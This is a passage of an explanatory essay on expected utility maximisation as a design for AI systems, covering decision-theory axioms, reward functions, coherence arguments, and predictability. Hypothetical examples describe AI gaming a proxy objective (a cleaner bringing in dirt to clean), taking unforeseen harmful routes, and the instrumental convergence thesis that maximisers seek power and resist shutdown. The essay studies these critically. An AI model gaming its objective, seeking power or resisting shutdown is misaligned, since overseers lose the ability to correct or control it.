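# Expected utility maximisation as a design for AI systems, and the risk of optimising the wrong criteria

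## What does it mean to build an AI system that maximises expected utility?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Daniel Bernoulli used an early version in 1738 to explain why people turn down bets that pay well on average, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944. The chooser gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each option, the chooser then averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, and picks the option with the highest average.

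An AI system can choose in the same way. Its designers write down what they want from it, turn those criteria into a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number), and have the system pick the action that scores highest on average. This design is attractive because it puts the system's aims in one place, where people can read and check them. But a system that searches hard for the highest score may also find whatever the designers got wrong or left out, so a small mistake in the criteria could do a lot of damage.

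### The formula, with a delivery robot

The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes the action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes to a customer. The short one crosses a busy road and takes ten minutes, but on one trip in twenty a car hits the robot and destroys the parcel. The long one goes over a footbridge and takes twenty-five minutes, but the robot always arrives. The operator gives a quick delivery a utility of 10, a slow one 8, and a crash −40.

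| Route | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−40) | 7.5 |
| Footbridge | 1 × 8 | 8 |

The robot takes the footbridge. If the operator had instead assigned the wreck a utility of −20, the road would score 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and the robot would cross it. The outcomes would still rank in the same order, quick then slow then wrecked, but the choice also depends on the size of the gaps between their utilities. The two routes tie when the wreck is set at −30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a similar case about whether to carry an umbrella, in which two sets of utilities rank the outcomes identically but lead to opposite choices.

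The scale of the utilities, however, makes no difference, so a utility of 8 means nothing by itself. If we double all the robot's utilities and add 100 to each, the footbridge still has the higher expected utility, 116 to 115. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes a choice, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which day was warmer.

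Utility is also different from money. Bernoulli imagined a lottery ticket with a half chance of 20,000 ducats and a half chance of nothing. A rich man would do well to buy it for 9,000, since it pays 10,000 on average, but a pauper would be foolish to, because the first few thousand ducats matter much more to him than the next few. Economists call an agent risk-neutral about money if it values a gamble at the average amount the gamble pays. An expected utility maximiser can be risk-neutral, but it can also be very cautious if its utility rises more and more slowly as it gets more money.

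### The four axioms

One way to arrive at the operator's −40 for a wreck is to measure what risks the operator would accept. This method goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern took it up. The operator chooses between a slow delivery for certain and a gamble between a quick delivery and a wreck, and we adjust the odds until the operator doesn't mind which. If that happens when the chance of a wreck is 4%, and a quick delivery has utility 10 and a slow one 8, then a wreck must have utility −40, since 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × (−40) = 8. If the operator would accept a chance of nearly 7%, a wreck has utility −20.

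This only works if the operator's preferences are consistent, and von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly what that requires. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their conditions as four axioms. Under *completeness*, the agent can compare any two lotteries, so it always either prefers one or is indifferent. Under *transitivity*, an agent that ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, also ranks C at least as high as A, which rules out circular preferences.

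*Continuity* requires that, for any bad, middling and good outcome, there is some probability at which a gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as the middling one for sure. So no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in return for a chance of a better one. As the encyclopedia points out, people do cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they have dropped, which means they accept a tiny chance of death for ten dollars, even though that sounds wrong.

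*Independence* means that whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them. If the agent prefers B to A, it also prefers a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and C, whatever C is. People readily violate independence, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. In one version of his example, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no utility function yields both preferences.

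By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of scale. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called "coherent". Whether a capable AI system must have coherent preferences is a separate dispute.

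Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences between acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world, and used a longer list of axioms to derive both a utility function and the probabilities. An agent's choices therefore reveal its beliefs as well as its desires.

### How AI took up the idea

Some of the first AI researchers, in the 1940s and 1950s, wanted to imitate human thinking. The idea that won out was to count a machine as more intelligent the better its choices serve, on average, the goal its builders gave it. By this standard, an action can be rational even if it turns out badly. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook built around the rational agent, give the example of a pedestrian who crosses a street and is hit by a door falling from an aircraft. Crossing was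 still rational, because it would nearly always have gone well and nobody could have foreseen the door.

Reinforcement learning turned the objective into a stream of numbers. The agent acts, its environment responds, and at each step a reward function gives the agent a score. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the purpose of training is to find the policy π that makes the total reward as high as possible on average:

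maximise over π: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that might happen under that policy, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes fifteen steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes seventeen, so the agent scores slightly higher by reaching it sooner. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats maximising expected reward as a case of maximising expected utility. The total reward from a run corresponds to the utility of an outcome, and the choice of a policy to the choice of an action.

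In 2004, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton made a bolder proposal, the "reward hypothesis", that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) worked out the conditions under which this holds. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains the result, a reward function of the usual kind can capture a goal if and only if the preferences behind that goal satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which concerns timing. Anyone who writes a reward function for a goal therefore assumes, intentionally or not, that those preferences satisfy the axioms. Abel and colleagues worry most about completeness. Some people think that happiness and justice have no common measure, but a reward function that covers both has to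 put them on a single scale.

The purest version of the idea is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it is a mathematical ideal of a maximiser.

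### Three meanings of "maximiser"

People can mean quite different things when they call an AI system an expected utility maximiser, and they often use arguments about one kind of system to draw conclusions about another.

In the weakest sense, a system maximises expected utility if some utility function fits its choices, so that it acts *as if* it were maximising. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes only this, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states its conclusion in the same "as if" terms. Such a system doesn't need to store a utility or multiply it by a probability. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, traditionally assumed that advanced AI would maximise expected utility in this sense.

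Saying that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility may be uninformative. Suppose a robot drives in circles until its battery dies. It perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of movements and 0 to every other. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that expected utility maximisation can trivially describe any behaviour if the utilities attach to whole histories of actions. The description becomes more informative when the utilities attach to something narrower, such as where a delivery robot's parcels end up, because some behaviour would then show it to be false.

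An *explicit* maximiser has a utility function written into it and uses it to decide what to do. The delivery robot with its three numbers is an example, and AIXI is one in theory. People who propose to state the criteria and let the system optimise them have this design in mind. Levine notes that exact belief updates take a great deal of computation and that the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially, so an explicit maximiser has to use approximations outside toy cases.

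Reinforcement learning is the dominant way to train AI agents. In these *reward-trained* models, the maximising happens during training, which adjusts the model so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely. The resulting model may or may not aim at reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it usually won't. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens the processing that led up to it. That processing was about rubbish and bins, so training would probably produce a robot that puts rubbish in bins without aiming to get the button pressed. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that aim to do so.

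The essay deals mainly with one family of training methods, and Turner grants that some trained agents might come to value reward strongly. But experiments support the more modest claim that a model's goal need not match the reward it was trained on. Levine cites some of them and writes that trained agents often fail to adopt the reward function as their own goal, especially when they are used in conditions that differ from training. Nobody yet has a theory that uses a model's training to predict what it will in effect pursue. So a designer who writes a reward function has specified what the training process maximises, but needs a further argument to show that the finished model maximises the same thing.

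### True utility and proxies

Somebody has to write down a function for both an explicit maximiser and a reward-trained model. The function that the system, or the process that trains it, actually optimises is called the "objective". It may not be the function the designers would have wanted.

Russell and Norvig give the example of a cleaner judged by how much dirt it picks up, because weighing dirt is easier than judging how clean a floor is. You want a clean floor, but a clever cleaner will get a good score by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleaning it up. The *true utility* is the utility function that fully captures what the people responsible for a system want from it, and usually nobody can write it down. The weight of the dirt is a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for true utility. This proxy is reasonable for a cleaner that only ever cleans, because more dirt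 in the bag then means a cleaner floor. It fails only when the cleaner finds a way to fill the bag that leaves the floor no better.

Some errors in an objective are harmless. In the delivery robot example, suppose that −40 is the right figure for a wreck. If the designer writes −35 by mistake, the road scores 7.75 and the footbridge still scores 8, so the robot takes the footbridge, as it should. If the designer writes −20, the robot takes the road. This second error is a *misspecification*, a difference between the objective and the true utility that changes which options rank higher. Although its arithmetic is correct, the robot will now cross the road on every trip and lose about one parcel in twenty.

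## Why would a designer choose expected utility?

A delivery firm could control its robots with rules, such as "take the footbridge in rush hour" or "never arrive more than half an hour late", and add another whenever something went wrong. A utility function has some advantages over a rulebook like this.

### What the numbers are good for

Rules contain trade-offs too, but they are hard to see. Suppose the firm's rules for the north of the city lead it to spend $60 on detours for every wreck they prevent, while its rules for the south pass up a detour that would prevent wrecks for $20 each. Either set of rules might look sensible alone, but moving $60 from the north to the south would prevent three wrecks instead of one. A single utility for a wreck rules out this waste, because the robots will then spend up to the same amount to avoid one wherever they are. AI Impacts' *What do coherence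 arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, compares inconsistent priorities to a company that cycles through three chief executives who disagree about everything. One week it tries to expand into textiles, the next it cuts everything outside its main business, and it wastes a lot of effort even if nobody is plotting against anybody.

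Writing utilities down as numbers also lets people check them. With a wreck at −40, the robot will cross the busy road whenever the chance of a crash is below 4%. A manager who has never heard of utility theory can judge whether one wreck in 25 trips is acceptable in exchange for making the other 24 quick. If the manager would accept only one in 100, the wreck should have a utility of −190, since 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−190) = 8, and the firm can change that number without changing anything else.

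The formula also separates beliefs from values. Suppose the city installs a traffic light and the chance of a crash falls from 5% to 1%. The road now scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−40) = 9.5, so the robot starts using it without any change to its utilities. The rule "take the footbridge" combines a fact about traffic with a judgement about parcels, so someone would have to remember the reason for it before they could safely delete it. The separation also makes faults easier to find. If the robot keeps choosing a bad route, the engineers can compare its probabilities with the crash records and ask the operator whether its utilities are right.

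The designer doesn't need to write new rules for new situations, provided that they lead to outcomes the designer has already valued. If a quick path opens through the park with a 2% chance of a wreck, it scores 9, and the robot can rank it on the first day. Learned habits don't always carry over to new situations. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes a simulation in which agents learned by reinforcement how much of their money to save. Those that had learned in a poor environment saved badly in a rich one, and vice versa. An agent that worked out its saving afresh from a utility function would at least be trying to solve the right problem.

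Some evidence suggests that explicit utilities help in practice. Recommender systems usually learn to predict what a customer will pick next, and they can miss how one purchase changes the value of another. Someone who has just bought a printer probably wants ink, not a second printer. Naudé reports that when researchers built economists' utility functions into such systems in 2021, the systems predicted choices more accurately.

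These are reasons of convenience, and a designer could decide that the convenience isn't worth the trouble. A more ambitious argument is that the designer has no real choice, because any sufficiently capable agent will end up maximising expected utility anyway.

### The money pump

The argument starts with the problems that inconsistent preferences can cause. AI Impacts gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and $30, and will pay a dollar to swap any fruit for one it prefers.

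| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and $1 for a quince | Quince | $29 |
| Quince and $1 for a pear | Pear | $28 |
| Pear and $1 for an apple | Apple | $27 |

The agent agreed to every trade, and it now has the apple it started with and three dollars less. After ten rounds it has an apple and no money. Philosophers call this a "money pump". No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's.

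Going round the cycle is a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy, here keeping the apple, is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. The coherence argument generalises from this case, claiming that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. Highly capable agents won't choose dominated strategies, since throwing away things you want is a kind of incompetence. So they will act as if they maximise expected utility.

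The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in 2007 and 2008, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find and remove their own irrationalities. Naudé accepts a version in which evolution eventually removes exploitable agents from the population.

If the argument is right, it greatly strengthens the case for writing down the utilities. A capable system would have a utility function even if nobody had written one, so the designer might as well choose it.

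### The missing theorem

People who make the coherence argument often cite theorems to support it. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined those theorems and argued that none of them proves what the argument needs.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses, trades or dominated strategies, and it gives an agent that breaks one of the four axioms no reason to start obeying it. The same is true of Savage's theorem. "Dutch book" arguments do involve guaranteed losses. If an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets on which it will lose money however things turn out. But these arguments constrain only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences among outcomes.

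The complete class theorem comes closest. By this theorem, a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that rules out no possible circumstance. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it gives no reason to think that a capable AI system must have complete preferences.

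Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can do neither, even when it has to pick one, and that a small bonus distinguishes this from indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you can't say that you prefer either, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer it. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference, which completeness rules out, a "preferential gap".

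In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump aimed at agents with gaps in their preferences. The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A−), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. It starts with A.

1. Someone offers to swap A for B. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers to swap B for A−. Again the agent has no preference, so it may accept.

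If it accepts both trades, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less, which is a dominated strategy because it could have kept both the egg and the dollar. Unlike the agent with the fruit, though, this agent never had to make the losing trade, because none of its preferences required it.

Thornley gives the agent a simple policy of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it swapped A for B. A− is worse than A, so the agent refuses the second swap and keeps the album. This leaves it no worse off by its own preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

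Thornley shows that the policy never forces the agent to choose something it likes less than another available option, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work out what it will do later. Suppose the agent passes up A and must then choose between B and C. It would only have passed up A if at least one of them was no worse than A. For the policy to force a worse choice, B would have to be worse than A, so that the policy rules it out, and C would have to be worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so the agent would not have passed up A.

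So this agent avoids every money pump for completeness, yet it can't be an expected utility maximiser, because a single utility function can't represent a gap in its preferences. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that a set of expected utilities can represent them instead. The agent prefers one option to another only if the first ranks higher under every member of the set. The drawback of the agent's policy is that it must remember what it has turned down. Two copies of the agent that both hold the album may respond differently to the same offer if only one of them used to own the egg.

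Giving up completeness also weakens the case for the other axioms. In his 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, but they all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### Replies to Thornley

One commenter on Thornley's essay responded by proving a coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and never pays more than it receives over a round trip. If it would pay to move from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, then it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. It also assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every move can compare every pair of states.

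The commenter thought it unfair to call the usual claim false just because it leaves out an assumption, since a summary in English never lists every assumption of a theorem. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics, which is that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, avoiding dominated strategies makes it an expected utility maximiser. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how misleading the usual summary is. That seems less important than the point they agreed on, because an AI designer would want to know about the completeness assumption.

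Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Wentworth had once written that nothing was wrong with an agent that refuses to swap anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. The two now argue that such an agent could commit in advance to more complete preferences and do strictly better by its original preferences.

Suppose a delivery system is designed for speed and safety but has no rate of exchange between them, so it rejects any change that makes either one worse. One change would make each trip three minutes faster but cause one extra wreck a year. Another would prevent three wrecks a year but make each trip a minute slower. The system rejects both. If it had a fixed rate of exchange that favoured both changes, its trips would be two minutes faster and it would have two fewer wrecks a year. The system misses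 a sure gain even though nobody has exploited it.

This is a serious objection to an agent that judges each offer separately. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that not every agent with gaps has to do this, and proves theorems on how such agents can avoid dominated strategies. The delivery system could compare whole plans. Accepting both changes is better than rejecting both on speed and on safety, so the system can prefer it without having any rate of exchange. Defenders of completeness can still argue that an agent with complete preferences would be simpler and just as capable. They may be right, which would give a designer a reason to prefer complete preferences but wouldn't show that capable agents must have them. Some designers want the gaps, and Thornley has proposed using them to build systems that accept being shut down.

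### Would a capable system bother?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to predict how an AI system behaves. But Bales finds no such argument for continuity, the axiom about tiny chances of terrible outcomes.

An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, another penny to avoid a 1% chance, another to avoid a 0.1% chance, and so on without end. The agent gets something for each penny, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may look foolish. A system that treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might behave like this, and it isn't obvious that anyone could exploit it. If a swindler promised to prevent infinite suffering for £100, the system would still have to assess whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 would do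 more good elsewhere.

Even if there were a money pump for every axiom, it wouldn't follow that capable AI systems avoid all the pumps. Developers do create some pressure to avoid them, because they work hard to make systems competent, drop the weaker ones, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. But many successful organisations remain exploitable in principle. On a company board, for example, Alice might rank three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, a cycle like the one with the fruit. Boards still use majority votes, so presumably the cycles do little harm or the votes have benefits that outweigh it.

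Bales argues that the same may be true of an AI system. A money pump only harms the system if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Someone who meets those conditions can usually find an easier way to swindle it, such as lying. The effort of making a system's preferences coherent could instead go into teaching it to spot lies. Exact maximisation also takes a great deal of computation.

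Naudé gives a formula for agents that have to pay for their thinking. Instead of expected utility alone, such an agent maximises

(1 − β) × E[U] − β × D(p, p₀)

where p₀ is how likely the agent was to choose each option before it started thinking, p is how likely it is afterwards, and D measures how far apart they are. The weight β lies between 0 and 1. When it is close to 0, the agent is nearly a full maximiser, and when it is close to 1, the agent mostly sticks to its habits.

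Cyclic preferences cause another problem if an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose the first system prefers a quince to an apple as part of a cycle, and the successor would break the cycle by preferring the apple. The successor might then pay to swap a quince for an apple, which is a worse outcome by the first system's preferences. So a system might choose not to remove its inconsistencies even if it could.

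The comparison with company boards has limits, and Bales offers it only as suggestive. Millions of people may use a single AI model, which gives them many chances to find a cycle in its preferences. Bales notes that someone who obtained an AI system's code might exploit it in ways that nobody could exploit a person. Still, the original argument requires capable systems to avoid *every* money pump, including ones that nobody will ever run, and that requirement looks much too strong.

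Bales thinks the pressure to avoid exploitation still tends to push AI systems towards behaving roughly like expected utility maximisers, mostly in situations that they often meet or where someone is likely to take advantage of them. AI Impacts reaches a similar view and adds that the push may often be too weak to matter. For it to change a system, the system (or someone with power over it) has to notice that the system's preferences are inconsistent, stand to lose enough to care, and be able to change them. And since any behaviour fits some utility function, we would also need to know what the system's utilities are about before we could learn much from the tendency.

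### Small worlds

If nothing forces a system to maximise expected utility, the designer has to ask where the method works well. Savage thought his expected utility theory suited "small worlds" rather than "large worlds", and explained the difference with two proverbs. In a small world you can always look before you leap, because you can list everything that might happen and decide in advance what you would do. In a large world you have to cross some bridges when you come to them.

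Naudé concludes that building AI on expected utility confines it to small worlds, meaning narrow applications such as chatbots and search engines, and that worries about whether AI shares human values are therefore somewhat less urgent. The second conclusion is much less convincing now, because Naudé was writing about the narrow systems of early 2023. Today's general-purpose agents take on open-ended work whose outcomes nobody could list beforehand, so it would be hard to argue that they are safe because they are confined to small worlds.

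The point about the theory is more convincing. The delivery robot's formula covers three outcomes: quick, slow and wrecked. If a child climbs onto the robot halfway across the footbridge, the formula has no term for it. Unless the designer has given the robot some other way to respond, it will treat the trip as a slow delivery and carry on. The designer can add more outcomes, but must first think of each one, then give it a utility and a probability for every route.

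The advantages of writing down the numbers do not depend on the coherence argument, so a designer can still have them. They are greatest for a system like a warehouse robot, whose parcels arrive on time, arrive late or break, and whose operator can say how bad each outcome would be. For a system that will meet situations nobody has listed, a designer might put numbers on some outcomes and leave other comparisons open, and no theorem shows that this would be irrational.

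## Does a stated utility function make behaviour predictable?

A stated utility function helps much more with some predictions than with others. Suppose a delivery firm has written down its robot's utilities. The firm may want to predict which of two familiar routes the robot will choose, whether the parcel will arrive, or what the robot will do on the way if it can find routes that nobody has listed.

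### Choices, outcomes and means

If the robot has only two routes, its utilities and probabilities determine its choice. The road scores 7.5 and the footbridge 8, so it will take the footbridge. To predict this, an observer needs the probabilities the robot uses, which may differ from the true ones. Levine gives the example of a pizza drone whose goal is sound but whose map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address, so it will set the pizza down in traffic.

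Behaviour alone doesn't reveal a robot's utilities. Suppose we see a robot take the footbridge instead of crossing the road. It might put the chance of a crash at 5% and the utility of a wreck at −40, or the chance at 10% and the utility at −15. The road scores 7.5 either way. If the robot then learns that the chance is 5%, it will stay on the footbridge if its utility for a wreck is −40, but if that utility is −15, the road's score rises to 8.75 and the robot will start crossing there. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of goals and beliefs, so nobody can infer both from behaviour without further assumptions.

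If we know an agent's utilities, however, we can work out its beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that relies on this. Suppose an agent that values only cures must choose between two drugs, each of which works on only one of two hidden illnesses. Experimenters control how common each illness is, and tell the agent. If it switches to drug A once A's illness makes up 60% of cases, the two drugs must look equally good to it at that point. So 0.6 times A's cure rate must equal 0.4 times B's, which means the agent believes A's cure rate is two-thirds of B's. By repeating this with other changes to the environment, the experimenters can reconstruct the causal model that the agent's choices imply, as long as it chooses nearly optimally each time. The theorem covers only simple decisions, in which the agent's choice doesn't change the circumstances that its score depends on.

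Suppose the robot now searches for its own routes. The firm can no longer calculate which route the robot will choose, because it doesn't know the options. It can still expect a quick delivery and an intact parcel if the robot plans well, since that outcome scores highest. If the robot finds that it can cut through a hospital's wards in ten minutes without meeting any cars, that route scores 10 and the robot takes it. The firm was right about the parcel, but it couldn't have foreseen the hospital route from its utilities, because they cover only deliveries and wrecks.

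In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can be confident of reaching the airport even though you can't predict a single turn, provided you know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city. In the same way, an amateur can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a weaker grandmaster, but can't guess Kasparov's next move any better than his opponent's.

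*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the online reference work Arbital, compares Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, with a hypothetical program called RandomBlue. You estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make next, and RandomBlue draws its moves at random from your estimates. You then have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you should expect to do far better against RandomBlue. A move that surprises you is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, and a strong move that you missed if Deep Blue did.

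If a capable robot takes a strange route, it has probably found one that scores higher than any the firm had thought of. The firm should be pleased only if the utilities are right.

Some of this uncertainty comes from the system's ability. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves unaided could play as well as Deep Blue, so programmers who wanted it to play better than they did had to give up predicting its moves. Very simple games like noughts and crosses are exceptions, because people already know the best play. A system no cleverer than its designers can also surprise them by searching among options that people find hard to think about, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes.

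### The function that fits any behaviour

So far the firm has known the utilities. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that we can predict nothing from the weaker claim that a capable system will maximise *some* utility function. People often make this claim and expect trouble from it alone.

The robot that drives in circles until its battery dies was one example of a trivial maximiser, and Shah's construction covers every other system too. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

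U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to whatever the system does at each step and less to anything else. A robot that only twitches on the floor is then a perfect maximiser, and so is one that always picks the option labelled "A". Nobody can money-pump them either. As Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an airline that sells you a flight to Paris and then a flight home has taken your money twice and left you where you started, but it hasn't exploited you if you wanted a trip to Paris.

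A utility function fitted to a system's behaviour is useless for predicting that behaviour, because you have to know what the system does before you can write the function down. A function that an engineer writes in advance doesn't have this problem. Shah accepts that a system with an explicit utility function would usually pursue recognisable goals, because a function that someone can write down is probably fairly simple.

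Shah makes a similar point about mistakes in utility functions. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some complete histories of the world and 0 to the rest, and someone wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which a person stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but no catastrophe follows. The usual worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe applies when the error concerns a broad concept, such as whether people care if their experiences are real.

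Grace accepts the construction but thinks it proves less than people suppose. Even if no behaviour is impossible for a maximiser, some behaviours may be much more likely than others. And a system whose actions *could* be coherent may still have inconsistent preferences.

Grace imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and finally accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. You are now paying $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes you can't attend. Perhaps the program preferred exactly that sequence of purchases. But if its goals are for you to have a good membership and to keep your money, and it weighs them differently from one offer to the next, then both the program and its makers have a reason to change it.

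Grace also guesses at the direction of the change. A system that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire. It will end up wanting roughly what it wanted before, and wasting less. Twitching robots are therefore an unlikely result, since AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things like money, points and clicks.

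This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Shah showed that coherence makes no difference, but it gives the firm only a rough prediction. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and observes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. We could also predict that the price would settle near twelve only because we knew the system was trading balls.

Some defenders of the older argument reply that training would weed out the twitching robot, because developers score AI systems on results. They may well be right, but then the prediction comes from how people train AI, and the coherence theorems add little to it.

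The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy answered Shah differently in a review of the essay. Kosoy agreed that the theorems don't show that a system will have goals, but read Yudkowsky as starting with an agent that already has them. For such an agent, Kosoy argued, expected utility is the right mathematical model. Shah agrees that the theorems describe how an agent with goals should think. Kosoy conceded that even this description tells us little unless we restrict what the utility function can be about.

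### States and histories

We could require utilities to depend only on the state of the world, such as where a parcel ends up, and not on how it got there. Then, if the delivery robot's choices among three houses form a cycle, like those of the agent with the fruit, the robot is not maximising expected utility unless it values all three houses equally. If utilities can depend on histories, the same choices are consistent with maximisation, because "house 1 when house 2 was available" and "house 1 when house 3 was available" count as different outcomes.

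The same defence works for the people who broke the independence axiom in Allais's example. They can say that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than just getting nothing. This treats the two as different outcomes, so some utility function fits both of their choices.

The restriction makes the theory testable, but it also leaves out things that people care about. If utilities depend only on where a parcel ends up, they can't distinguish a robot that came over the footbridge from one that came through the hospital. A firm that cares about the route has to include some of the history in the utilities. If the firm has written those utilities down, they still give specific predictions, but someone who only assumes that a utility function exists can predict much less. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise concludes that strong results about maximisers typically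 need some constraint on their utility functions.

A researcher can also propose a utility function first and then test it against behaviour, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does. Suppose the proposed function gives an agent +1 for reaching some cheese and −1 otherwise. To allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly, the method finds the most random policy that achieves each attainable average score. It then measures how well the best predictor among these policies matches what the agent does. An agent that reliably avoids the cheese can count as just as goal-directed as one that reliably finds it, because the function helps to predict both.

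### Power and shutdown

Even if we know nothing about a system's goal, we may be able to guess what would help the system achieve it, because money, information and staying switched on are useful for almost any purpose. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to develop it, and Stuart Russell summarised the case for self-preservation as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Many people conclude that maximisers of most utility functions will seek power and resist shutdown.

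In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out how much of this follows from expected utility theory. The agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, until it reaches a final outcome. The agent has more power at a given point in the tree if its choices from then on can bring about a wider range of lotteries over the final outcomes.

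Tarsney then considers a "random agent", an expected utility maximiser whose utilities are themselves drawn by lottery. This lottery favours no outcome over any other, rules out no range of utilities, and has no chance of producing an agent indifferent to everything. The agent breaks ties at random.

Suppose a parcel can end up in Leeds, York or Hull. One van will take it to Leeds or York, whichever the agent asks for, and another will take it to any of the three. The second van gives the agent more power, because it offers every lottery over towns that the first does, plus others. Tarsney proves that in any case like this, a random agent is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power. If the agent never values two towns equally, its favourite will be Hull one time in three, and it will pick the second van. Otherwise it is indifferent between the vans and tosses a coin, so it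 picks the second van two times in three overall.

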